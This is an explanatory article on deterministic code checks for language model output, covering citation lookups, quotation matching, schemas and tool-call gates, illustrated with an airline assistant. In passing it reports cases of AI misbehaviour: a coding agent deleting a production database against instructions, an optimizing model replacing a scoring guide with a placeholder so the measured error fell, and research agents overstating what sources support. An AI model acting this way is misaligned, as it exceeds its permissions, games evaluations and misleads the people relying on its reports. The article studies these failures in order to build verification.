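# Deterministic verification of language model output

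## What a deterministic verification layer is

A deterministic verification layer is ordinary code that checks a language model's output before a person reads it or another program acts on it. The code applies fixed rules to test, for example, whether a document number is on a list, whether a sentence occurs in a file, or whether the fare rules allow a cancellation. Given the same output and the same reference data, a rule returns the same result every time. Language models lack this consistency, which is much of the reason for using the layer.

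A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model generates its answer one token at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero.

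Users also encounter this variation. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers to many questions were reliable, but some were out of date, and in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4 percent on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

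A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model generates. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. One common remedy is retrieval, in which a search step finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Retrieval grounding also requires the model to base its answer on those documents, but the model can still get them wrong.

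Models also act through tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something, such as cancel a booking. The model only writes the request and ordinary software carries it out, so code can intervene before the action happens.

### An airline assistant

Suppose an airline runs an assistant built from these parts. A customer who booked a flight this morning asks whether she can still get her money back. The airline's software retrieves a few policy documents and passes them to the model, which produces:

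- a sentence informing the customer that she is due a full refund, with a citation to policy document P-14;
- a quotation from P-14: "Passengers who cancel within 24 hours of booking receive a full refund.";
- a refund record in JSON, a common text format for data: `{"booking": "K7Q2MX", "amount": 240.00, "currency": "USD"}`;
- a proposed tool call, `cancel_reservation("K7Q2MX")`.

Each part raises its own question, and the citation raises two.

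| Part of the output | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation to P-14 | Was P-14 among the documents the model received? | Code: look the number up in the list |
| Quotation | Does this sentence occur in P-14? | Code: search the text of P-14 |
| Claim that a refund is due | Does P-14 support the claim? | Judgement, by a person or a model |
| Refund record | Does the record have the right fields, types and allowed values? | Code: compare it with a schema, a machine-readable description of all three |
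| `cancel_reservation` call | Do the rules allow this cancellation now? | Code: read the booking in the database and apply the rules |

### Questions for code and questions for judgement

Most of the questions in the table are decidable, meaning a fixed procedure always answers them yes or no. But no lookup can establish whether a source supports a claim, that is, whether its content gives good reason to accept the claim. Someone or something has to read both texts and judge.

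The line between the two kinds of question depends a good deal on how people write their rules. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies by how strict or fuzzy their wording is, and content moderation contains both kinds. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but enforcing a ban on hateful speech takes a trained model, which will sometimes make mistakes. Similarly, if an airline's rule says "within 24 hours of booking", code can check it by comparing two timestamps. If the rule says "in exceptional circumstances", the airline can make it decidable only by substituting a list of circumstances, which will give the wrong result for some customers.

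When a question is decidable, the case for using code is strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule: "Wherever a deterministic check exists, use it." The usual alternative is LLM-as-a-judge, in which a second language model grades the first one's output. The judge may score identical outputs differently between runs, and a model tends to be lenient when grading its own output. Using a different model does not fully solve this. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that another model's answer is external to the first model but not independent of it, because the same kind of mechanism generates the errors in both. Checking output against a list of document numbers avoids this shared source of error.

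Checking with code also takes far less computation than checking with a model. *NOMOS* (2026) compared the two on simulated airline tasks. The model verifier needed 347 calls over 250 simulations, one for each decision that would have changed the database. Translating the written policy into code took 40 model calls, but after that the coded rules needed none and took about three microseconds per decision. Task success did not differ significantly between the two, though a test of that size could miss a modest difference.

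The easiest option is to write the rule into the model's instructions and hope the model follows it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

But the questions that code can settle are often not the most important ones. In November 2022, an Air Canada customer, Jake Moffatt, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a real Air Canada page, but the policy there excluded requests made after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest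 and fees. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model. Either way, a check that the link led to a real page would have passed the answer.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the same gap across 14 models that wrote research reports with links to their sources. For the frontier models at least 94 percent of the links worked, yet the linked pages bore out only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. With GPT-5.4 every link worked and fewer than half of the claims held up. (A model did the comparing, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it, so the exact percentages deserve some slack. The gap is too wide for that to explain it away.)

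Newer models have not closed this gap. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven research systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, on four sets of questions. For every system and every set, at least 22 percent of the main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited documents warranted. But the newest models almost never cite works that do not exist, according to a Stanford study that Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (in Russian). So with the best models, checking that a source exists probably catches fewer errors than it used to.

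This is a good argument against relying on code alone, but a much weaker one against using code where it applies, because a lookup takes almost no compute and leaves the judge with a narrower job. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) includes an instruction telling a verifying model that code has already checked the format, the permissions and the existence of the evidence, and that it should judge only the remaining questions of meaning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, adds the rule that a rejection by code overrides an approval by a model, never the reverse. The rule comes from months of running automatic prompt-improvement systems for contract and compliance review. Wahi still uses model judges, since nothing else can assess meaning at that scale.

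The balance also depends on what the model is doing. The most important check on a written answer is usually whether the evidence supports it. When a model is about to cancel a booking, the most important check may well be whether the fare rules allow the cancellation, which code can often determine.

### Three places to put a check

The earliest place for a check is during generation. The model picks one token at a time, so software can block every token that would break a schema. This technique is called constrained decoding, and it prevents the model from producing a refund record with a missing field. It can also limit citations to the documents the model received, so the model cannot cite P-41 if the airline supplied only P-09, P-14 and P-22. However, a model that must cite one of these three documents will do so even when none is relevant to the question. Also, a check during generation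 can use only the text produced so far.

After the model finishes an answer and before the user sees it, code can extract the citations, look each one up and search for each quotation. For the extraction, Onweller and colleagues used a parser that pairs each claim with its links without using a model. Checking at this stage delays the answer. Many chat products show words as the model produces them, which can put a false quotation on the customer's screen before the code can withhold it.

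The last place for a check is between a proposed tool call and its execution. A check here, called a gate, takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and either allows or rejects the call. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, show why the position matters with a `cancel_reservation` tool from a simulated airline. The tool may confirm that the booking exists and then cancel it without an error, even when the rules forbid cancellation because of the fare class or because the passenger has already taken one of the flights. Inspecting the assistant's closing message would not help, because by then the booking is gone and the message may well report success.

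### What a pass guarantees

The guarantee has the same general form wherever the check sits. Write *y* for the output and *P* for the property under test. Write *D* for the reference data, meaning whatever the check compares the output with: the supplied documents, a registry of published works, a schema, or a database's current state. Then:

**If *y* passes, *P* holds of *y* relative to *D*.**

For the citation to P-14, *D* is the list of documents that the model received for this answer, and *P* is the property that every document number in the answer appears in *D*. A pass means only that P-14 was on the list, so P-14 may not be about refunds. Reddy and colleagues make a similarly narrow claim about gates. They promise that a known forbidden action will not go through, but not that the assistant will complete its task.

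Passing the check shows nothing about any property other than *P*. The quotation can match word for word and still mislead if the next sentence of P-14 excludes promotional fares. The refund record can fit its schema and contain the wrong amount. A check can also confirm every item that a model put forward without showing that nothing is missing, which is Yin's distinction between correctness and completeness. If the assistant left out an exception in another policy, every citation in its answer can still pass.

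The checks do not catch errors in *D*. If the airline replaced P-14 last week and nobody updated the document store, the old sentence will still pass the quotation check. Yin studied verification in mathematics, behaviour monitoring, medical diagnosis and code generation, and traced every failure to the information the verifier was given rather than to its accuracy. One verifier had passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the language model under test supplied it with the wrong subproblems. This is a reason to prevent the model from changing *D*, since an assistant that could write its own list of valid policy numbers could make any policy number pass the citation check.

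The rule can be wrong even when the reference data is sound, and a deterministic check will then repeat the same wrong verdict. Wahi describes a case in which one model rated codebases from 1 to 5 while a second model kept rewriting the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose with no ratings in it, and the evaluation code, which couldn't parse the prose, silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the original scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Every component had behaved as specified, and the code promoted the placeholder instructions as the best version yet.

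More ordinary rules also make mistakes. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses logical rules to decide which third-party tools an AI agent may use. In a test on 16 tools, half of them malicious, the best configuration judged 14 correctly (88 percent). Adding evidence from the tools' source code exposed more risky behaviour, but it also led the rules to block more of the harmless tools. Because the rules treat the same evidence the same way on every run, an engineer can reproduce each mistake and find the rule that caused it.

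## Checking that a cited source exists

How hard this check is depends on what the model may cite. A closed-set citation must point to one of the documents the model received for that answer, so the code can compare it with a short, complete list. An open-world citation can point to any published work. No complete list of those exists, so checking one means searching incomplete registries and deciding whether the closest record is close enough to count as a match.

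### Citations to supplied documents

For a closed set of documents, this check takes a few lines of code. Before calling the model, the software labels each document's text with an ID. It also tells the model to cite in one fixed format, such as the ID in square brackets. The code then extracts every citation in that format from the answer and checks whether its ID is on the list of assigned IDs. If the airline assistant received P-09, P-14 and P-22, a citation to P-14 passes and a citation to P-41 fails.

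If the code deletes only the invented ID, P-41, the customer sees a sentence with no source and no hint that the model made one up. Deleting the whole sentence is safer, but the rest of the answer may depend on it. When money is at stake, an airline might prefer to block the entire answer. The extraction step can also go wrong. A strict pattern will reject "P14", a harmless slip that the code can correct before testing the ID. It will also miss "according to our refund policy", because the phrase contains no ID.

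Constrained decoding can prevent a model from inventing source IDs. *Guarantees*, from the documentation for the citation library citeformer, describes three ways to do this. For models that developers run on their own machines, the library sets the probability of every ID outside the allowed list to zero before the model picks its next token. For hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, it sends a schema that lists the allowed IDs, and the provider rejects any answer that breaks the schema. For Anthropic's models, it relies on Anthropic's citation feature, which returns the index number of a supplied document. In one test, the prompt demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when there were only six sources. The model complied every time unless constrained decoding blocked those IDs.

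This does remove a useful warning, though. An invented P-41 may be a sign that the model found nothing relevant in the documents, whereas a restricted model will cite one of them anyway. Adding a "no source" option to the list gives the model a way out, if it takes it. (The strictest setting in citeformer, which requires a citation for every sentence, has an odder side effect. By default it cuts sentences off at 240 characters, in the middle of a clause if necessary.)

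The model can also cite a valid but wrong ID when the software doesn't restrict its output. It may take a sentence from P-14 and credit it to P-09, and comparing IDs with a list won't catch the mistake because P-09 is on the list.

### Dead and invented web addresses

The obvious way to check a web page that an assistant cites is to request it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) adds a second step for addresses that fail, which is to look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed and has since gone offline, while the lack of one means the model probably invented the address.

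Dead pages and invented addresses have different remedies. A dead page suggests that the model used a real but outdated search index, whereas an invented address suggests that it had no page at all. Across ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 5 to 18 percent of addresses did not work, and 3 to 13 percent also had no archived copy. Every broken address from four of the OpenAI models appeared to be invented, but about 65 percent of those from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a long report, had once been real.

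These figures come from models of 2025 or earlier, and Onweller and colleagues have since found that nearly all the links from frontier models work. The test also misclassifies some real pages as invented, because the archive never copied them before they disappeared. Some publishers refuse automated requests with the error code 403, and 7 to 17 percent of addresses in one of the two datasets returned this error. A cruder checker would count these addresses as broken, but Rao and colleagues did not, and when they opened a sample in a real browser, 99.7 percent of the pages were there.

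Models can use the checker themselves and replace the addresses that fail. With the checker, the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

### Looking up a published work

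References to papers and books need a registry. Crossref holds the records behind most scholarly DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are large indexes of scholarly work. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe a complete lookup procedure:

1. **Parse.** Rules split each reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI.
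2. **Resolve the identifier.** If the reference has a DOI, the code looks it up in Crossref.
3. **Search by title.** The code requests up to five candidates each from Semantic Scholar and Crossref.
4. **Score.** The code compares every candidate with the reference, field by field.
5. **Label.** Two cut-offs turn the best score into a verdict.

The score is a weighted sum, in which each field gets a value between 0 and 1:

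**score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue**

The title value measures how much the words overlap, and the author value measures how much the last names overlap. The year value is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if it is one year off, and 0 otherwise. The label is "existing" for a score of at least 0.85, "unresolved" for a score from 0.60 up to 0.85, and "fabricated" for a lower score or a reference with no candidate.

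With these weights, a reference to a real paper with an entirely wrong author list scores 0.80 and ends up unresolved. If only the year is wrong, even by ten years, the reference scores exactly 0.85 and passes. If all the other fields match, a title similarity of 0.75 is enough to pass. So a reference classed as "existing" closely resembles a real work but may still contain errors.

Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 of the verdicts by hand against Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They agreed with 31 of the 32 "existing" labels and 29 of the 33 "fabricated" ones. Of the 35 unresolved references, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and they could not resolve the other 15. The "existing" and "fabricated" labels were therefore mostly correct, but 36 to 61 percent of all references in the study were left unresolved, depending on the model and prompt.

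The same study shows why checking a reference's format is no substitute for checking that the source exists. The models, all from before 2026 and working without search, wrote well-formatted references, but at most 47.5 percent were labeled "existing". When the prompt asked for works from recent years, Claude Sonnet's share fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent, even though nearly all of its references had dates in the requested range.

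Dropping the middle band has a drawback. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used similar weights with cut-offs of 80 and 65 on a 100-point scale, and classified everything below 65 as hallucinated. A model with web search then reviewed 75 references from each band. It found that all 75 in the top band were real, as were 71 in the middle band and 8 of those classified as hallucinated, an error rate of roughly one in nine for the lowest band.

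### The HALLMARK benchmark

A small manual check can't show which kinds of error a checker misses. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a test set for this purpose, with 2,526 references, 1,036 sound and 1,490 faulty. The sound references are mostly to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. Most of the faulty ones are altered copies of real references, and 108 were found by other people in published papers.

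The faults fall into 14 types at three levels of difficulty. Easy faults include a DOI that does not resolve and authors named John Doe and Jane Smith. Medium faults require comparing fields, such as when a real title is listed with another paper's authors. Hard faults include titles that differ from a real title by a word or two, and realistic references to papers that do not exist.

Two numbers describe each checker. The detection rate is the share of faulty references that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound references that it wrongly flags. These are results on the main development set of 1,119 references:

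| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 0.218 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.476 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.906 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.916 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 0.967 | 0.478 |
| Rule-based tool alone | 0.820 | 0.051 |
| Rule-based tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 |

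DOI lookup rarely flags a correct reference, but it misses nearly four in five faulty ones, because many references have no DOI and an altered reference often keeps a working DOI. The lookup caught 57 percent of the easy faults and about a tenth of the others.

The models working alone judge each reference from memory, and they differ greatly in how readily they flag references they don't recognise. Even with the same model name, prompt and settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose from 0.781 in May 2026 to 0.916 in September, presumably because something had changed on the servers running it.

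Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faults but did not reduce its false positives. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. To isolate the effect of this habit, Kim and colleagues applied fixed rules to the results from three databases. Flagging a reference when any one of the three lacked it gave a false positive rate of 0.729. Flagging it only when all three lacked it gave 0.049, because each database covers only part of the literature and often lacks a real paper. However, the second rule caught only a quarter of the faults, because it checks for a matching title and many faulty references have one.

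The rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, flags a reference if no registry has the work, or if the record it finds differs in the authors, the venue or another field. It returns "uncertain" when it can't settle a reference. In the cascade, which is the last row of the table, only the uncertain references go to a language model that can run its own searches. The tool settled 882 of the 1,119 references without a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the remaining 237 and could not settle 84 of them, which the scoring counted as flagged.

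bibtex-updater's detection rate of 0.990, with a false positive rate of 0.037, is far better than any other result in the table. It is an upper bound, though, because the same team developed the tool alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories partly match the tool's own checks. On a second set of references, the cascade's false positive rate was 0.058.

The order of the two stages also matters. When Kim and colleagues ran the tool first, then added its findings to GPT-5.1's prompt and let the model decide, it caught 48 percent of the swapped author lists, compared with 98.5 percent for the tool alone. The model had evidently dismissed correct findings as database errors, which is a good argument for Wahi's rule that a rejection by code should stand.

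### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with a false positive rate of 0.037, most flags can be wrong if few references are fake. Suppose that 10 references in 1,000 are fake. The cascade catches 0.990 × 10, or about 10 of them, but it also flags 0.037 × 990, or about 37, of the sound ones. Only about 10 of the 47 flags, or one in five, are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of references that are fake:

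**share of flags that are right = (detection rate × *p*) ÷ (detection rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))**

With the same 1,000 references, GPT-5.1 with database searches would flag about 483, and only one flag in fifty would be right. Its detection rate is almost as good as the cascade's, so the difference comes almost entirely from false positives, which add up because there are 99 sound references for every fake one.

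*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated *p* for real papers by checking 111 million references in four collections. By August 2025, about 1.9 percent of references were hallucinated on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. The estimate was 0.4 percent for the preprint server arXiv, and 0.2 to 0.3 percent for bioRxiv and PubMed Central, which cover biology and medicine. If the cascade's error rates stayed the same, about a third of its flags would be correct on SSRN and fewer than a tenth on arXiv.

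The cascade's flags are much more reliable for raw model output. Naser found that ten models hallucinated between 11 and 57 percent of the references they wrote from memory. Even at 11 percent, about three in four of the cascade's flags would be right. But as models improve and invent fewer references, *p* falls, and each flag is less likely to be right even though the checker hasn't changed. With the newest models, which almost never invent a work, a builder should probably treat a failed lookup as a reason to check the reference again.

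### Where lookups fail

False positive rates in ordinary use can be much higher than 0.037. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. Each checker wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. The tool with the fewest false alarms missed 15 of the 33 problematic references, and the tool that missed only one raised 36 false alarms. Three documents are a small sample, but a plausible reason for the gap is that HALLMARK supplies each reference as labelled fields, whereas a tool that starts from a PDF first has to work out where the title ends and the journal begins.

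Gaps in the registries cause many of the other false alarms. The first pass by Zhao, Wang and colleagues matched 95.1 percent of references. Much of the remainder was reports, news articles and other non-academic sources, or titles that the parser had garbled. Some references still had no match after further cleaning and a search of Google Scholar, even in papers that predate ChatGPT. The team therefore counted only the rise above the pre-ChatGPT level as hallucination. This gives a reasonable estimate of the total, but it cannot show that any particular reference is fake.

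Coverage also varies by field. On biomedical papers, bibtex-updater gave inconclusive results for 71 percent of the valid references, compared with about 14 percent of all references in machine learning. Registries are also sometimes unavailable. During the HALLMARK tests, Semantic Scholar rejected every request made with the team's access key. A checker that treats a refused request as "no such work" will wrongly report real works as nonexistent, so the code has to record the two results separately.

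Very new papers are hard to check because Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex can take weeks or months to add a preprint. Models that judge from memory do even worse. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of sound references to papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76 percent for 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 7 percent in both periods, but 95 percent of a set of real biomedical papers from 2026. In 89 percent of the false alarms on that set, across all the models tested, the stated reason was that 2026 was in the future, a mistake that a rule using the computer's clock would avoid.

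Lookups also miss fake references that closely resemble real ones. Kim and colleagues give the example of "Attention Is All You Want", which changes one word in the title of the well-known machine-learning paper "Attention Is All You Need". A DOI lookup accepts the fake if the DOI and author names are correct. Fuzzy title matching may accept it too, because a match loose enough to allow typos can also allow a changed word. The rule-based tool caught 88.5 percent of references of this type, and GPT-5.1 alone caught 57.7 percent.

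A reference can also include a working DOI that belongs to a different paper, and a check that stops once the DOI resolves will pass it. To catch this error, the check also has to compare the title and authors in the resolved record with those in the reference. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score the match from 0 to 10, then applies fixed cut-offs to sort references into exact matches, minor errors and major errors. If an identifier leads to a paper with a very different title, a second model call reviews the case. The system sorted 88.9 percent of its physics test references correctly, but the comparison is no longer deterministic because it uses a model.

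Better models may produce more of these subtle errors. In an older set of references that ChatGPT had actually generated, GPT-4 invented fewer works than GPT-3.5, and more of its errors were small changes to real works. The rule-based tool caught 99 percent of the faulty references from GPT-3.5 but only 84 percent of those from GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94 and 58 percent, respectively.

People also disagree about which errors count. Four of the 14 error types in HALLMARK describe real works cited with mistakes, such as a wrong venue or missing authors. These types make up about a quarter of the faulty references. If flagging them counts as a false accusation, the rule-based tool overtakes the cascade, because more of the cascade's score comes from catching them.

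Published definitions of a hallucinated reference differ in how much of the reference must be wrong. The machine-learning conference ICML told its reviewers to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title, so a swapped author list did not qualify. ICLR (2026), a similar conference, also acted on references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, required proof that some of the information was fabricated and did not count references that were merely incomplete. Readers need to know the definition behind each hallucination rate before they can compare two of them, and a team that builds a checker has to pick a definition before it can set the cut-offs.

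### Courts and conferences

In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

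Legal citations suit automatic lookup because many contain a volume, a series and a page number, which together identify a case much as a DOI identifies a paper. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its CourtListener database and flags those it can't find. A match shows that the case exists, but the case may not support the lawyer's point, or a higher court may have overturned it. Free Law Project is still building a tool to identify overturned cases, which lawyers now look up in paid services.

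Other checkers combine lookup with a model. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source tool that extracts the citations from a filing and checks whether each case is real and supports the text. The team tried it on 26 court filings containing false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no error rates, so it's hard to tell how much a lawyer could rely on the checker.

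Ordinary scientific review catches few fake references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimated that 85 percent of the hallucinated references remained. After the NeurIPS 2025 conference, the AI-detection company GPTZero audited the 4,841 accepted papers and found hallucinated citations in 53. It also scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 and published a list of 50 with confirmed hallucinated citations.

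ICLR then screened its submissions itself. Its software extracted the references and checked them against several bibliographic databases and a web search. ICLR reports that the system had a significant false positive rate. For example, it would flag a real paper in another language if the authors had translated its title into English. At least three people therefore looked at every submission with flagged references. ICLR rejected the submissions with confirmed cases and offered the authors an appeal.

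This took so much work because large conferences receive so many references. Kim and colleagues estimate that a conference with 10,000 submissions receives about half a million. Even at the cascade's false positive rate, the software would flag roughly 18,000 sound references.

A single fake reference can also get a paper rejected. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. In 2026, ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged their references and experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist. In *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asks what one such reference reveals about the rest of a paper, and whether authors should just be allowed to correct it.

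## Checking quotations against the source text

Once code has confirmed that a cited document exists, it can check whether the document contains the quoted words. This also catches quotations credited to the wrong document, which checking IDs against a list of valid ones would miss.

In some systems, the model writes out the quotation and code searches for it in the cited document. In others, the model only identifies a passage and code copies the text from the stored document onto the screen, so the model cannot alter the displayed words.

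### Searching for a quotation that the model wrote

The search can be strict or loose. Suppose that P-22 contains this sentence:

> Passengers on promotional fares are not eligible for a refund after the first 24 hours.

The table lists four tests, starting with the strictest. Each of them can pass a misleading quotation.

| Test | A quotation passes if | Misleading quotation that passes |
|---|---|---|
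| Exact | the same characters occur in the source without a gap | "eligible for a refund after the first 24 hours" |
| Normalised | it matches exactly after code removes differences in formatting | "a fee of $502", where the source has "a fee of $50" and a raised 2 for a footnote |
| Elided | the pieces on either side of an ellipsis occur in the source in the same order | "Passengers on promotional fares are … eligible for a refund after the first 24 hours" |
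| Fuzzy | it is similar enough to some part of the source | "Passengers on promotional fares are eligible for a refund after the first 24 hours" |

Even an exact-match test accepts a quotation that starts just after the word "not". It also finds "refundable" inside "non-refundable". Requiring complete sentences would prevent both errors, but it would also reject many fair partial quotations.

The exact test also rejects genuine quotations over trivial differences. The source may have curly quotation marks where the model's output has straight ones, or a line break where the output has a space. Normalising both texts before the search removes these differences. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set of rules. Its code puts Unicode characters into a standard form, because the same letter can have several encodings. It then converts everything to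 lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and reduces each run of spaces to a single space. It also removes reference markers, list bullets and table markup.

These steps rarely change the meaning, but the choice of Unicode normalization form can. NFKC converts superscript digits to ordinary ones, so a $50 fee with footnote marker 2 becomes $502 in the table.

When a quotation contains ellipses, Zhang and colleagues split it at each one and look for the fragments, in order, in the cited section. The code ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. Under this rule, an ellipsis can replace the word "not" or join two sentences that are paragraphs apart. A model could even add a negation. The quotation "Passengers who cancel within 24 hours of booking … do not … receive a full refund" could pass because "do not" is too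 short to be checked. Limiting the distance between fragments would catch joins between distant sentences, but not the missing "not".

Fuzzy matching accepts changed words as well. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging how new a research paper's ideas are, checks quotations with a common formula:

**similarity = 2*M* ÷ *T***

Here *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. (The system counts tokens, which are roughly words.) The sentence in P-22 has 15 words. Deleting "not" reverses the rule but leaves 14 words, all of which match, so the similarity is 28 ÷ 29, or 0.97. The rewording "Passengers on promotional fares are not eligible for refunds after 24 hours" preserves the rule, but only 11 of its 12 words match, so it scores 22 ÷ 27, or 0.81. A cut-off of 0.82 would therefore accept the reversed rule and reject the accurate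 rewording.

Raising the cut-off doesn't help much, since one missing word barely changes the score of a long sentence. Dropping *k* words from a sentence of *n* words gives a similarity of 2(*n* − *k*) ÷ (2*n* − *k*), so a cut-off of 0.8 allows a model to drop up to a third of the words. Replacing a word lowers the score more than dropping one, but a model could still replace one word in five.

Cut-offs of about 0.8 are nevertheless common. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) uses 0.8 to find quotations in PDFs, but only if an exact search has failed and the quotation has at least five words. *mimeo* (2026), which describes a pipeline for turning experts' public writing into instructions for AI agents, uses 0.82. It accepts any quotation shorter than 20 characters without searching for it, because short strings are hard to match reliably,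 so the words "full refund" would pass even if the source never mentioned refunds.

The quotation checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels any similarity of 0.8 or more "exact". It also compares the quotation with the whole passage instead of the closest part of it, so a perfect quotation that makes up a tenth of the passage scores at most 0.18, which the code labels "inaccurate".

Fuzzy matching is much safer for finding the quoted passage than for judging whether the quotation is accurate. After locating the closest sentence, the code can display the source's words in place of the model's, which would restore a "not" that the model left out. The rest of the answer may then contradict the quotation, but the reader can see the contradiction. The code could also reject any match in which the differing words include a number, a negation or a word like "unless".

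### How often models misquote

Zhang and colleagues measured misquotation in 14 models, using four clinical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They had a model write three questions from each of 74 guideline subsections, for a total of 222. For each question, they gave every model the same retrieved sections and told it to follow each clinical claim with a section ID and a short quotation copied word for word. Code then searched the cited section for each quotation.

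The table gives the percentage of quotations that passed at each step for six of the models:

| Model | Exact | Added by normalising | Added by allowing ellipses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 78.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
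| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 66.2 |

The other eight models all scored at least 94.5 percent in total. So the strongest models copy text they are given almost perfectly, and the check mostly matters for small, cheap models. Normalising matters for those models too, since an exact search would have rejected more than half of Haiku's quotations. An exact search would also have wrongly rejected some of Opus 5's quotations, all of which differed from the source only in formatting.

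Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these are close to best-case conditions, because they wrote the questions from text in the guidelines. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, extract safety information from 300 aviation accident reports and quote its evidence. It did worse, with only 54 to 59 percent of its quotations matching word for word, depending on how the researchers chose the examples in the prompt.

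A text search can also catch errors that a strong model misses as the checker. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 caught 55.5 percent of these. Most of the examples contained quotations, and in 92 percent of the ones that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A simple search of only that page would have caught these errors, but a search of the whole case would probably have found the words on another page and passed the citation.

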